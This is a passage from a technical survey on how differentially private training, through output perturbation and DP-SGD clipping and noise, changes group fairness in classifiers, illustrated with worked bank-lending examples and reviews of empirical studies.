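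They used geometric margins, which can rank people differently from angular ones. The difference may have been small in their data, since they converted the features to zeros and ones and shortened any vector above a set length, which tends to make lengths more alike. They also removed records from the Default dataset until women outnumbered men by ten to one, and privacy still affected the two groups similarly. We would expect this from the formula, because a group's size doesn't affect its expected rate once θ and σ are fixed.

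A bank that wants to know whether noise will harm a group should therefore compare the groups' angular margins under the reference model, because equal approval rates alone don't rule out harm.

### The gap of the model that the bank releases

The expected gap is an average over all the models that the bank might have released. The bank releases only one, and every applicant's decision depends on the same draw of noise. In an example from Kulynych and colleagues, private models at ε = 0.5 classified a 56-year-old patient's malignant tumour as benign in 42% of training runs. A hospital that deployed one of these models would give this patient the same answer every time.

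Whole groups can share the same luck. To see this in the first example, let θ = (0.5, −0.5, 0.1) and give each applicant one of three profiles:

- (1, 0, 0), for 80% of group A
- (0, 1, 0), for the remaining 20% of both groups
- (0, 0, 1), for 80% of group B

The margins are the same as before, so the expected gaps are too. But each profile depends on a single parameter, and the released model either approves everyone with that profile or refuses them all. The gap can therefore only be 80 points in favour of A, zero, or 80 points in favour of B.

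| σ | A ahead by 80 points | No gap | B ahead by 80 points | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% of draws | 84% | 0% | 13 points |
| 0.5 | 35% | 55% | 9% | 21 points |
| 5 | 27% | 50% | 23% | 3 points |

At σ = 5, the expected gap is 3 points, but half of all draws produce a gap of 80 points. More applicants would not bring the gap closer to its expected value, because a single noisy model gives everyone with the same profile the same decision. Drawing fresh noise for each applicant would bring the gap close to its expected value in a large population, but each fresh model would be another noisy copy of the secret parameters, and the privacy losses would add up.

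Real applicants are more varied, so the noise in their scores is less closely correlated. The correlation between the noise in two people's scores is the cosine of the angle between their feature vectors. If the vectors in a group point in many different directions, much of the noise cancels out across the group. If they share a large component, such as the constant feature that many linear models include, the noise shifts the whole group's scores together.

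The difference between the expected gap and the released one also matters when the noise is small. In the population with normally distributed margins, the expected gap is 0.12 points at σ = 0.01. Cutting σ to 0.001 makes it a hundred times smaller, because the people just above the boundary who lose approval nearly balance the people just below it who gain it. In a single released model this balance can fail, because the same noise applies to everyone and may push most borderline members of a group the same way. At σ = 0.01, group B's approval rate varies from draw to draw with a standard deviation of up to 2.4 points, and that standard deviation falls only tenfold when σ falls tenfold. So ten times as much data can make the expected gap a hundred times smaller but the typical change in the released model only ten times smaller. The bound of Mangold and colleagues, which covers the released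 model, also shrinks tenfold.

Averaging signed gaps over many training runs estimates the expected gap, but gaps in opposite directions cancel out. In the three-profile example at σ = 5, the average signed gap is 3 points, while the average absolute gap is 40 points. Someone who will be subject to only one model should care more about the average absolute gap.

In neural networks, the randomness of ordinary training also makes fairness vary. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) cites work on language models in which changing only the random seed caused a huge variance in fairness. A difference in fairness between one private network and one non-private network may therefore be due to their seeds as much as to privacy.

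### Individual fairness

Individual fairness requires a classifier to treat similar people similarly, whatever their group. Kulynych and colleagues argue that the randomness in private training does not make a classifier fair in this sense, because it comes before the predictions. Once a bank has trained its classifier, the classifier is a fixed rule. It may consistently favour one of two equally qualified applicants for no good reason, even if both had the same chance of being favoured before training.

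Emelianov and Perrot prove that the effect of output perturbation on individual fairness is bounded but grows with the dimension of the model. A simple example (again, not from their paper) shows how dimension can matter. Suppose we measure individual fairness by the most that the score can change when the features move by one unit. For a linear classifier, this is the length of its parameter vector. The mean squared length after adding noise is ‖θ‖² + pσ². If ‖θ‖ = 1 and σ = 0.1, the typical length is 1.1 with 20 parameters and 3.3 with 1,000. Noise gives weight to features that the reference model ignored, so two applicants who differ only in those features can receive quite different scores.

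The number of parameters does not appear in Φ(m/σ), but adding features can still change the expected gap between groups by changing θ and the angular margins.

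## Why clipping and noise cost some groups more than others

Angular margins explain how output perturbation changes a linear classifier's approval rates, but they do not cover clipping, and neural networks have no equally simple formula. Researchers studying why DP-SGD harms some groups more than others have mostly analyzed the loss rather than the classifier's decisions. The loss changes smoothly with the parameters, so they can use calculus to separate the effect of clipping from that of noise and trace each to properties of a group's data.

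### Excess risk and curvature

Tran, Dinh and Fioretto (2021), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization under the Fairness Lens*, measure what privacy costs a group by the group's excess risk,

R_g = 𝔼[loss of the private model on group g] − loss of the reference model on group g.

Each loss is an average over the group's members, and the expectation is over the randomness of private training. The excess risk gap of a group is |R_g − R|, where R is the excess risk for everyone. With two groups, a group's gap is |R_A − R_B| times the other group's share of the data. If one group has 90% of the records, its gap is therefore one ninth of the other group's.

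Their Theorem 1 approximates this gap for output perturbation. Let θ* be the reference model's parameters and ψ the noise vector, whose coordinates are independent with mean zero and standard deviation σ.

1. Expand the group's loss around θ*. Moving by ψ changes it by about ψ·g + ½ψᵀHψ, where g is the gradient of the group's loss and H is its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives.
2. Average over the noise. The term ψ·g disappears, because ψ is as likely to point one way as the opposite way.
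3. In ψᵀHψ, products of different coordinates average to zero and each squared coordinate averages to σ². What remains is σ² times the sum of H's diagonal entries, which is the trace Tr(H).

A group's excess risk is therefore about ½σ²Tr(H_g), and its gap is about

½σ² · |Tr(H_g) − Tr(H)|,

where H without a subscript is the Hessian for everyone. The trace measures total curvature. If a group's loss sits at the bottom of a narrow valley, almost any push raises it quickly, while a group in a wide basin hardly notices the same push. A regulariser adds the same curvature for every group, so it cancels out of the gap.

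The paper writes the Hessian as a sum over a group's records, but the derivation needs an average because the losses are averages. Using a sum would make the same noise appear to harm a group nine times as large about nine times as much. Using an average removes this dependence on group size.

Suppose a bank has 10,000 customers and its usual privacy settings, so that σ = 0.21, and that the traces are 0.05 for group A and 0.20 for group B. The excess risks are then about 0.0011 and 0.0044. With 100,000 customers, σ is ten times smaller and both excess risks are a hundred times smaller, if the traces stay the same. (The bank examples here are illustrations and do not come from the papers.)

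### Which groups have high curvature

In logistic regression, a person with features x and predicted repayment probability q contributes q(1 − q)‖x‖² to the trace, regardless of the true outcome. The factor q(1 − q) is largest, at 0.25, on the decision boundary and falls to 0.045 at a score of 3, where q is 95%. Tran and colleagues prove that, for any number of labels, the corresponding factor is largest when the model gives every label the same probability and zero when it is certain of one.

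The factor ‖x‖² explains why people with long feature vectors tend to suffer more. Doubling the length of x quadruples this factor, but it also doubles the score and moves x away from the boundary, which shrinks the other factor. For a given direction of x, the curvature, which is the product of the two factors, peaks at a score of about 2.4, where the model gives its predicted class a probability of 92%. Curvature is therefore a poor guide to whose decisions are easily changed, because angular margins do not depend on length.

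Long feature vectors often belong to people with unusual characteristics, partly because of how analysts prepare data. Tran and colleagues standardised every feature to have mean zero and variance one. If 2% of customers have a yes-or-no characteristic, standardising turns "yes" into 7.0 and "no" into −0.14. That feature adds 49 to the vector's squared length for customers who have the characteristic and 0.02 for everyone else.

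For a linear model with squared error, the Hessian does not depend on the predictions, and a group's excess risk is exactly σ² times the average of ‖x‖² over its members. Corollary 2 of the paper concludes that output perturbation is fair in this setting if the groups have equal average norms, but the derivation requires equal average *squared* norms. Suppose everyone in group A has a feature vector of length 1, while half of group B have length 0.2 and half have length 1.8. Both groups have an average length of 1, but their average squared lengths are 1 and 1.64, so group B's excess risk is 64% higher.

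In experiments with private logistic regression, averaged over 100 draws of the noise, Tran and colleagues found that groups with larger traces had larger excess risks. Standardising the features separately within each group narrowed the gaps. To do this, a bank would need to know each applicant's group when it makes a decision, and it may not be allowed to ask for that information.

### One step of DP-SGD

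Theorem 2 applies the same kind of expansion to one step of DP-SGD. Let g be the average gradient over all the data, ḡ the same average after clipping each record's gradient, g_k the unclipped average for group k, and η the learning rate. After the step, group k's expected loss is approximately its current loss plus three terms.

| Term | Formula |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −η g_k·g + ½η² 𝔼[gᵀH_k g] |
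| Clipping | η g_k·(g − ḡ) + ½η² (𝔼[ḡᵀH_k ḡ] − 𝔼[gᵀH_k g]) |
| Noise | ½η² s² Tr(H_k) |

The expectations are over the random choice of batch, so g and ḡ inside them stand for batch averages. Here s is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate of the averaged gradient.

The noise term has the same form as in output perturbation, so noise harms groups with high curvature more. The published term omits the division of the noise by the batch size, although the paper's algorithm includes it. For batches of 32 records, which Tran and colleagues used in their experiments, this makes the term 32², or 1,024, times too large. The error does not change which group loses more from noise, but it affects any comparison between noise and clipping.

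The main part of the clipping term is η g_k·(g − ḡ), where g − ḡ is the part of the average gradient that clipping removes. Clipping reduces the step's progress for the group if this vector points the same way as the group's own gradient, g_k, and helps the group if it points the opposite way. The part of the term with the Hessians was negligible in the experiments.

In logistic regression, a record's gradient has length |q − y|·‖x‖, where q is the predicted probability of repayment, y is 1 for repayment and 0 for default, and x is the feature vector. A customer with a score of 3 who defaults has a gradient about 20 times as long as that of a customer with the same features who repays. Clipping therefore mostly affects people whose outcomes the model predicts badly and people with long feature vectors.

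Lowering the clipping norm C reduces the added loss from noise but increases the added loss from clipping. Lowering the learning rate η leaves the total added loss from noise about the same. The noise term in each step shrinks with η², while the clipping term shrinks only with η. But training then needs more steps, and for a fixed privacy guarantee the noise variance in each step must grow roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

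### How much Theorem 3 can explain

To say which group clipping hurts more, Tran and colleagues derive a sufficient condition. They assume two groups, convex and smooth losses, a small enough learning rate and batches whose gradients vary little. Let p_A and p_B be the groups' shares of the data. Clipping then costs group B more than group A in a given step if

‖g_B‖ · (p_B − p_B²/2) ≥ (5/2)C + ‖g_A‖ · (1 + p_A + p_A²/2).

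For a group B with 10% of the data, the bracket on the left is 0.095 and the one on the right is 2.305. Dividing through by 0.095 gives

‖g_B‖ ≥ 26.3 · C + 24.3 · ‖g_A‖.

Few real groups will come close to meeting this condition. In logistic regression with feature vectors of norm at most 1, every gradient also has norm at most 1, so the condition can hold only if C is below 0.038.

The condition also fails to hold in cases where clipping does obvious damage. In the earlier example with values of 10 and 0, clipping at C = 1 moves the solution from 2.5 to 1/3. If the records at 10, a quarter of the data, form one group, its loss (half the squared error) rises from 28.1 to 46.7, while the other group's loss falls from 3.1 to 0.06. The condition does not hold at any point as training moves from 0 to 1/3. At the start, the smaller group's gradient is ten times the clipping norm and the other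 group's gradient is zero, but the left side of the condition is only 2.19 and the right side is 2.5.

The condition is so strict because its proof assumes that the groups' gradients point in the least favourable directions relative to each other. A large group can also meet it more easily. If group B had 90% of the data, the multiples would fall to 5.1 and 2.2. The theorem proves that a large enough difference in gradient length causes unequal harm even without noise, but it cannot explain the moderate differences found in practice or why small groups in particular should lose more.

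Other evidence supports the link with gradient length. On a bank marketing dataset, Tran and colleagues found that the group with longer gradients also had larger excess risk. When they added penalties to the training loss for differences between groups in the clipping term and in curvature, unfairness fell on six of eight datasets. *SoftAdaClip* (2025) compares each subgroup's gradient norm before and after clipping, and finds that subgroups with larger norms lost more of their gradient and that the model performed worse on them.

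### Clipping changes the direction of the average gradient

Esipova, Ghomi and colleagues (2022), in *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment*, argue that gradient length only partly explains the unequal effect on groups. Clipping shortens a record's gradient without changing its direction, but clipping some gradients more than others changes the direction of their average, an effect they call gradient misalignment.

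Suppose every record in group A, with 90% of the data, has the gradient (1, 0), and every record in group B has the gradient (0, 9). The average is (0.9, 0.9). With C = 1, clipping shortens group B's gradients to (0, 1), and the average becomes (0.9, 0.1). The new average is 29% shorter and has turned by 39 degrees, so it points in nearly the same direction as group A's gradient.

The table shows how fast a small step against each average gradient lowers the groups' losses, per unit of learning rate.

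| | Average gradient | Fall in A's loss | Fall in B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | (0.9, 0.9) | 0.9 | 8.1 |
| Clipped length, original direction | (0.64, 0.64) | 0.64 | 5.8 |
| Ordinary clipping, C = 1 | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| All gradients divided by 9 | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The bank could correct the length by raising the learning rate by 41%, but no learning rate would correct the direction. Multiplying the rate by nine after ordinary clipping would restore group B's progress, but it would also move the model nine times as far as it should along group A's axis.

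Errors in direction can also change where training ends. In the example with values of 10 and 0, when θ is between 1/3 and 2.5, a step using the unclipped gradient increases θ, while a step using the clipped gradient decreases it. An error in length alone would slow training but not change where it ends, because the gradient would still be zero at the original minimum.

Esipova and colleagues compared the two errors by training two models without noise on images of handwritten digits, with the digit 8 reduced to about 1% of the training set. One model used the clipped gradient's length with the original gradient's direction, and the other used the original length with the clipped direction.

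| | Accuracy on digit 2 | Accuracy on digit 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong length only | 99.0% | 93.5% |
| Wrong direction only | 96.8% | 84.1% |

Direction errors did more damage to both digits, and far more to the rare one.

Esipova and colleagues also derive a condition based on angles. Let φ_B be the angle between group B's gradient and the average gradient, and φ̄_B the same angle after clipping. If every step uses the whole dataset, misalignment costs group B more than group A when

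‖ḡ‖(cos φ_B − cos φ̄_B) > (‖g_A‖/‖g_B‖) · ‖ḡ‖(cos φ_A − cos φ̄_A) + ‖ḡ‖²/‖g_B‖.

The left side measures how far clipping turns the average away from group B. In the two-dimensional example, the left side is 0.54 and the right side is 0.06, so the condition holds. Theorem 3 of Tran and colleagues would require group B's gradient to have length 51, but its length is 9. Similarly, in a network trained on the Adult income data, the lower bound behind Theorem 3 was negative at every step, even though clipping harmed one group more. The angle-based bound closely followed the actual difference due to direction.

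The angle-based condition also assumes a convex loss and a small learning rate. We can check it only if we know both groups' gradients, so we can use it to diagnose a training step but not to predict which groups privacy will harm. Esipova and colleagues point out that we also can't add up the terms from all the steps to get the final model's excess risk, because private and non-private training soon reach different parameters.

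### Scaling all gradients alike

If unequal clipping causes misalignment, one remedy is to shrink every gradient by the same factor. An existing method, DPSGD-Global, multiplies each gradient by C/Z, where Z is meant to exceed the length of every gradient. It discards any gradient longer than Z. Esipova and colleagues noted that the discarded gradients may come mainly from underrepresented groups. Their variant, DPSGD-Global-Adapt, keeps those gradients and adjusts Z during training.

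1. Multiply each gradient of length Z or less by C/Z.
2. Shrink each longer gradient to length C.
3. Add up the results, add noise with standard deviation z · C, divide by the batch size and update the parameters, as in DP-SGD.
4. Count the gradients longer than τ · Z, where τ is a tolerance chosen in advance, and add noise to the count to keep it private.
5. Raise Z if the noisy count is above a target share of the batch, and lower it otherwise.

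The method does not require group labels, and it narrowed the gaps in accuracy and loss on all four datasets that Esipova and colleagues tested.

Its first two steps give the same result as clipping at Z and then multiplying everything by C/Z. The algorithm scales the noise in the same way, so it is DP-SGD with a changing clipping norm Z and a learning rate of ηC/Z. Zhao, Rehn and colleagues (2025) also treat it as a special case of adaptive clipping in *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping*. It therefore still trades off clipping against noise. In the two-dimensional example, Z = 9 keeps the original direction but makes the average gradient nine times too short. Raising the learning rate ninefold restores the gradient's length but also multiplies the noise by nine.

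Adapting the clipping norm can also bias a model towards the majority. Zhao and colleagues give an example without noise, in which 60% of the values are 0, 40% are 1 and the model is trained to estimate their mean, 0.4. The algorithm adjusts the clipping norm with the aim that half of the gradients exceed it. Once the estimate is close to 0, the majority's gradients are tiny and only the other 40% exceed the norm, so the algorithm keeps lowering it. Eventually the norm is so low that every record has nearly the same influence, however far it is from the estimate. The estimate then goes to 0 because more records have that value. Their remedy is to set a minimum for the clipping norm.

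Another approach gives each group its own clipping norm. In *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy*, Xu, Du and Wu (2020) adjust each group's contribution according to how much clipping distorts it. In the two-dimensional example, a norm of 1 for group A and 9 for group B would leave the average gradient unchanged. But the noise has to hide any single record, including one from group B, so it must be as large as if the norm were 9 for everyone. The method also requires a group label for every training record. Esipova and colleagues warn that collecting these labels creates its own privacy risks and may be prohibited.

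### Weak features and rare examples

The theory so far takes the gradients and curvature as given. Two papers from 2026 instead analyse what a small neural network learns during DP-SGD. Both use artificial data in which one part of each input contains a feature that identifies the class and the other contains random background.

In *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, each class has a common feature and a rare one. The upper bound on a group's test loss includes a privacy error proportional to 1/(Λ · γ · F), where γ is the group's share of the data, F is the length of its feature divided by the standard deviation of the noise, and Λ is C divided by the combined length of feature and background. Since the noise is itself proportional to C, the clipping norm cancels, and the privacy error is proportional to

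(1 + background length / feature length) / γ.

Halving a group's share of the data therefore doubles this part of the bound. A weak feature also raises it, especially if the feature is much shorter than the background.

In the paper's simulation, the background has a length of about 2. The largest group has 44% of the data and a feature of length 4, while the smallest has 11% and a feature of length 0.5. With these values, the formula's upper bound on the privacy error is 13 times larger for the smallest group than for the largest. The actual losses need not differ by the same factor, but the differences between groups in the simulation widened as the noise increased.

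This emphasis on group size seems to contradict Tran and colleagues, who changed the relative sizes of groups in three datasets and saw little effect on excess risk. The disagreement may come from the two-layer analysis's assumption that the features of different groups are at right angles, so a network learns nothing about one group's feature from another group's records. In a bank's data, income and debt probably predict repayment in much the same way for both groups, so a small group benefits from the large group's records.

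In an experiment from the same paper, cutting the training images of the digit 5 from 3,000 to 100 lowered the private model's accuracy on that digit from 97% to 71%. A model trained without privacy would probably also do worse with only 100 examples, but the paper gives no non-private results, so it is unclear how much of the drop is due to privacy.

*Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examines rare examples within a class. For example, a badly written 7 may lack the usual shape but share an odd detail with a few training images, and a network that has memorised that detail can classify the 7 correctly. Differential privacy restricts this kind of memorisation because it limits what a model can learn from any one record. In the paper's analysis, clipping slows the memorisation and noise corrupts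 what the network has memorised.

Zhang and colleagues derive one upper bound on the error for all data, based on the class's main feature, and another for rare examples, based on memorised details. Privacy noise weakens both, but in the second bound its effect grows with the square root of the input's dimension. With 1,000 dimensions, equally strong features and details, and 95% confidence, the noise term is about 12 times larger for rare examples. They conclude that noise increases error more on rare examples. A faster-rising upper bound does not prove a faster-rising error, but their experiments are consistent with that conclusion. On two image datasets, non-private models were about equally accurate on typical and atypical images, while private models at epsilon = 8 were clearly less accurate on the atypical ones.

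Memorisation can explain a difference between demographic groups only if one group has more examples that the model must memorise, because members of a minority are not necessarily atypical examples. One group could have more of these examples if a bank's features describe salaried customers well and self-employed customers badly, and that group has more self-employed people.

### Loss compared with decisions

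Theorem 1 of the loss-based theory estimates how much a group loses on average over many draws of the noise, whereas the Lipschitz bound of Mangold and colleagues applies to the one model that the bank releases.

The term ψ·g averages to zero in Theorem 1, but it still affects any single model. At the reference model, the gradient for everyone is zero, but the gradients for the separate groups usually are not. Suppose the gradients for groups A and B differ by a vector of length 0.05. With σ = 0.21, one draw of noise changes the difference between the groups' losses by a random amount with standard deviation 0.0105, about three times the expected difference of 0.0033 in the earlier example. As with approval rates, the standard deviation shrinks more slowly than the expected difference as the data grow, so with ten times as many customers it is about 30 times the expected difference. The noise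 draw can therefore largely determine which group loses more in the released model.

Theorem 1 is also an approximation, and a poor one when the noise is large. It predicts that noise with a standard deviation of 5 in the score of a person on the decision boundary raises the logistic loss by 3.1 on average. The actual rise is 1.4, because the logistic loss grows roughly linearly far from the boundary, while the approximation grows quadratically. The Lipschitz bound holds for any amount of noise, but it may be too loose to be useful when the noise is large. However, for DP-SGD, Theorem 2 includes clipping, which the distance bound of Mangold and colleagues leaves out.

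Groups can also differ in loss without differing in acceptance rates. Suppose a bank uses a linear model of only income and debt, with no constant term, and each applicant in group A has a counterpart in group B with three times the income and three times the debt. The two feature vectors point in the same direction, so every such model, private or not, gives both applicants the same decision, and the acceptance rates are identical in every draw of the noise. The excess risk can still differ. If the applicant in group A has a feature vector of length 1 and a score of 0.5, the counterpart in group B has a vector of length 3 and a score of 1.5. At σ = 0.2, the excess risk is 0.005 for the applicant in group A and 0.027 for the one in group B.

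Acceptance rates can also change a lot when there is no excess risk gap. Suppose everyone in group A repays and has a score of 0.5, everyone in group B defaults and has a score of −0.5, and all the feature vectors have length 1. By symmetry, noise raises both groups' average loss by the same amount. But at σ = 0.5, the expected acceptance rate falls from 100% to 84% in group A and rises from 0% to 16% in group B, so the demographic parity gap shrinks by 32 points. A bank that has to answer for its approval rates should measure them directly, because the excess risk gap doesn't determine how they change.

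## What experiments with DP-SGD find

Most experiments on privacy and group fairness train neural networks with DP-SGD, and no theorem bounds how much this changes group fairness. The results largely show that privacy can reduce accuracy more for small groups than for large ones. Researchers still disagree about how often other fairness measures get worse, and about whether better training settings prevent the harm.

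### Rare groups lose more accuracy

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a network to classify gender in 30,000 photographs of faces, of which only 500 showed people with darker skin. Private training lowered accuracy more on the darker-skinned faces. With tweets, accuracy fell more on the 1,000 written in African-American English than on the 60,000 in Standard American English. In photographs of plants and animals, the private network almost matched the non-private one on common classes but did much worse on rarer ones. Reptiles were fairly rare in the data, yet both networks classified them well, so rarity alone does not determine which groups lose accuracy.

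One experiment used images of handwritten digits to separate the effects of clipping and noise, and cut the training examples of the digit 8 from 5,851 to 500.

| Training | Accuracy on digit 8 |
|---|---|
| No clipping or noise | 97% |
| Clipping only | 93% |
| Noise only | 93% |
| Both (ε = 6.23) | 77% |

Clipping alone and noise alone each lowered accuracy on the rare digit by 4 percentage points, but together they lowered it by 20. Clipping shrinks the rare digit's large gradients until they are no bigger than the noise. Accuracy on the digit 2, which kept all its examples, fell only from 99% to 98%.

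*Neither Private Nor Fair* (Farrand, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2020) found that the harm appears even when the imbalance is mild. The researchers trained networks to detect smiles in 30,000 celebrity photographs and varied the share of men from 0.1% to 30%. With 30% men, privacy added 5.1 points to the accuracy gap between women and men at ε = 16.2, a very weak guarantee, and 5.2 points at ε = 4.98. With 0.1% men (30 photographs), it added 19 points at ε = 16.2 and 52 points at ε = 4.98.

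At ε = 1.15, however, the accuracy gap was close to that of the non-private model except at the most extreme imbalance. But overall accuracy was much lower, falling from 91.7% to 71.1% with 10% men. Farrand and colleagues suggest that so much noise hides the signal from everyone's photographs, which moves the model closer to guessing and makes the groups more equal. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) similarly reports that when privacy lowers accuracy in every subgroup, fairness metrics can improve because the gap between groups narrows.

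### Tuning the private model

*An Empirical Analysis of Fairness Notions under Differential Privacy* (Santana de Oliveira, Kaplan and colleagues, 2023) argued that earlier experiments had put private models at a disadvantage. Researchers usually picked the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate and batch size) that worked best without privacy, then reused them for DP-SGD. This criticism does not apply to every experiment, since Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov chose the learning rate for their digit-classification networks based on the private model's accuracy.

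On each of five datasets, Santana de Oliveira and colleagues compared a non-private network, a private network with the same hyperparameters, and a private network with its own hyperparameters. They grouped people by both sex and race and measured the largest gap between any two groups. The table gives the demographic parity gap in percentage points. Two of the datasets come from the census surveys behind Folktables, and LSAC records whether law students passed the bar exam.

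| Dataset | No privacy | Private, reused settings | Private, own settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 27.5 | 46.8 | 23.8 |
| ACS Income | 42.2 | 61.1 | 25.6 |
| ACS Employment | 43.8 | 53.2 | 31.5 |
| LSAC | 30.6 | 20.1 | 16.9 |
| COMPAS | 51.0 | 33.2 | 36.9 |

With its own settings, the private network had a smaller gap than the non-private one on every dataset. It also ranked people almost as well. AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, fell by at most 0.014 on four datasets and by 0.038 on LSAC. The paper suggests that clipping and noise may act as regularisation, but says this needs a more formal analysis.

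Other metrics improved less consistently. On Adult, the largest difference in AUC between groups rose from 0.126 to 0.184. The equalized odds gap on Adult was exactly 0.8 in all ten training runs, which suggests that a few people in one very small group determined it.

### A larger test of tuning

Demelius and colleagues tested the claim on six datasets at ε = 5. They compared men with women on Adult, LSAC and COMPAS, and people with and without vision difficulty on ACSEmployment. On CelebA, the network predicted gender, and the groups were people with and without eyeglasses. On the digit images, they compared the digit 8, with about 90% of its examples removed, with the digit 2. Demographic parity does not apply to the digit comparison because the groups are the labels.

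For each dataset, the procedure was as follows.

1. Train non-private networks with up to 128 combinations of hyperparameters and keep the best.
2. Train private networks with that same combination and three clipping norms, and keep the best clipping norm. This is the untuned private model.
3. Search up to 384 combinations, including the clipping norm, for the best private network. This is the tuned private model.
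4. Compare the models on separate test data, using five training runs of each and a one-sided t-test at the 5% level.

The five runs came from five-fold cross-validation, in which each run holds out a different fifth of the training data to evaluate the settings. For ACSEmployment and the image datasets, the searches covered 50 non-private and 150 private combinations of settings, chosen at random.

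The table shows the average gaps, in percentage points, when "best" means most accurate.

| Dataset | Accuracy gap, no privacy | Untuned private | Tuned private | Demographic parity gap, no privacy | Untuned private | Tuned private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 11.3 | 12.0 | 11.8 | 17.1 | 18.3 | 16.8 |
| LSAC | 2.0 | 2.2 | below 2.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| COMPAS | 4.9 | 11.5 | 2.7 | 26.4 | 5.0 | 27.0 |
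| ACSEmployment | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 38.5 | 41.4 | 41.0 |
| CelebA | 5.4 | 9.1 | 9.3 | 39.9 | 39.1 | 39.1 |
| Digits | 8.8 | 33.4 | 36.3 | | | |

(The paper prints 9.2 for the tuned accuracy gap on LSAC. This is probably a misprint, since the paper also lists that gap as a significant improvement on 2.2.)

Without tuning, privacy significantly widened the accuracy gap on four of the six datasets: Adult, COMPAS, CelebA and the digits. The increase ranged from less than 1 point on Adult to 25 points on the digits. The demographic parity gap widened significantly on two of the five datasets where it applies, by 1.2 points on Adult and 2.9 points on ACSEmployment.

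Tuning made the private model more accurate on all six datasets, but it only sometimes improved fairness. It removed the demographic parity harm on Adult and the accuracy harm on COMPAS. It did not significantly improve demographic parity on ACSEmployment or the accuracy gap on CelebA and the digits.

Demelius and colleagues did not correct for the number of tests they ran. From their published means and standard deviations, we calculate that a difference as large as the one on Adult would arise by chance about 2% of the time, so it would not remain significant after a standard correction for testing five datasets. The difference on ACSEmployment would remain significant, since one that large would arise by chance less than 0.1% of the time. Any two of the five runs also share three quarters of their training records, so the t-tests probably overstate the certainty of both differences. But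 harm was too common overall to be due to chance. Across all the fairness metrics and all three ways of choosing the best model, the untuned private model was significantly worse in 29 of 65 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about three.

Even beyond the best-performing settings, private models with similar, high accuracy tended to have similar accuracy gaps between groups. Settings that worked well without privacy produced unpredictable gaps when reused for private training. The researchers therefore recommend tuning the private model directly, but do not consider this a reliable way to fix unfairness. Choosing settings for fairness as well as accuracy would have gained little more, because the most accurate private models differed little in fairness.

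The two papers even report opposite results on employment data. Santana de Oliveira and colleagues found a smaller demographic parity gap in the tuned private model than in the non-private one, while Demelius and colleagues found a larger gap. The most likely reason is that they compared different groups. One paper divided people by sex and race, and the other by vision difficulty, which affects only 2% of the people in the data. Choosing the model by AUC instead of accuracy does not explain the difference, since Demelius and colleagues got the same gaps either way.

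DPSGD-Global-Adapt, the variant that scales most gradients by the same factor, also gave mixed results. When Demelius and colleagues tuned both it and ordinary DP-SGD for accuracy, the variant reduced the accuracy gap from 9.3 to 8.0 points on CelebA and from 36.3 to 25.6 on the digits, but both gaps remained well above those of the non-private models. It did not significantly improve demographic parity on any dataset. Because it seldom made results worse, they still consider it a reasonable alternative to ordinary DP-SGD.

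### Why one gap can grow while another shrinks

On COMPAS, untuned private training more than doubled the accuracy gap but cut the demographic parity gap from 26.4 to 5.0 points. In at least one run, the private network predicted "no re-arrest" for everyone. This leaves no demographic parity gap, but it leaves an accuracy gap because a larger share of men than of women were re-arrested and therefore misclassified.

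In the bank example from the earlier sections, the two metrics can diverge in either direction. Each group has 100 applicants. The first column repeats the results for the original non-private classifier, and the two private models are hypothetical.

| | No privacy | Private model that refuses most people | Private model with lopsided errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, would repay: approved / refused | 54 / 6 | 24 / 36 | 60 / 0 |
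| A, would default: approved / refused | 10 / 30 | 4 / 36 | 16 / 24 |
| B, would repay: approved / refused | 32 / 8 | 14 / 26 | 26 / 14 |
| B, would default: approved / refused | 6 / 54 | 4 / 56 | 0 / 60 |
| Approval rates, A and B | 64% and 38% | 28% and 18% | 76% and 26% |
| Demographic parity gap | 26 points | 10 points | 50 points |
| Accuracy, A and B | 84% and 86% | 60% and 70% | 84% and 86% |
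| Accuracy gap | −2 points | −10 points | −2 points |

The model that refuses most people a loan produces a pattern similar to the COMPAS result. The demographic parity gap narrows because few people in either group get a loan. The accuracy gap widens because group A has more people who would repay, so wrongful refusals lower accuracy more for that group.

The model with lopsided errors makes the same number of mistakes in each group as the non-private classifier, but its mistakes are all wrongful approvals in group A and all wrongful refusals in group B. Accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally, so the accuracy gap stays the same while the demographic parity gap nearly doubles.

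The rule for choosing a model can affect the result as much as the choice of fairness metric. When Demelius and colleagues chose the COMPAS hyperparameters and clipping norm by AUC instead of accuracy, untuned private training *raised* the demographic parity gap from 27.4 to 33.1 points. AUC depends only on how a model ranks people, whereas accuracy and demographic parity also depend on the cut-off between the two predictions.

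A badly chosen clipping norm can also make privacy look harmless. With the norm that gave the lowest accuracy of the three, DP-SGD did no significant harm to demographic parity on any dataset. On ACSEmployment, this norm lowered accuracy from 83% to 66% and the demographic parity gap from 41 to 17 points, so someone who checked only demographic parity would prefer the less accurate model.

### The privacy cost of tuning

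Every tuning run uses the private data, so the ε of the final run understates the total privacy loss. Santana de Oliveira and colleagues estimated their total at ε = 27. The final model accounts for 5, the cross-validation for 20 (each record was used in four of the five runs, at 5 each) and the search for 2. Demelius and colleagues report ε = 5 without counting the search. Simply adding up 384 hyperparameter combinations at 20 each would give ε = 7,680, which is too large to provide a meaningful privacy guarantee.

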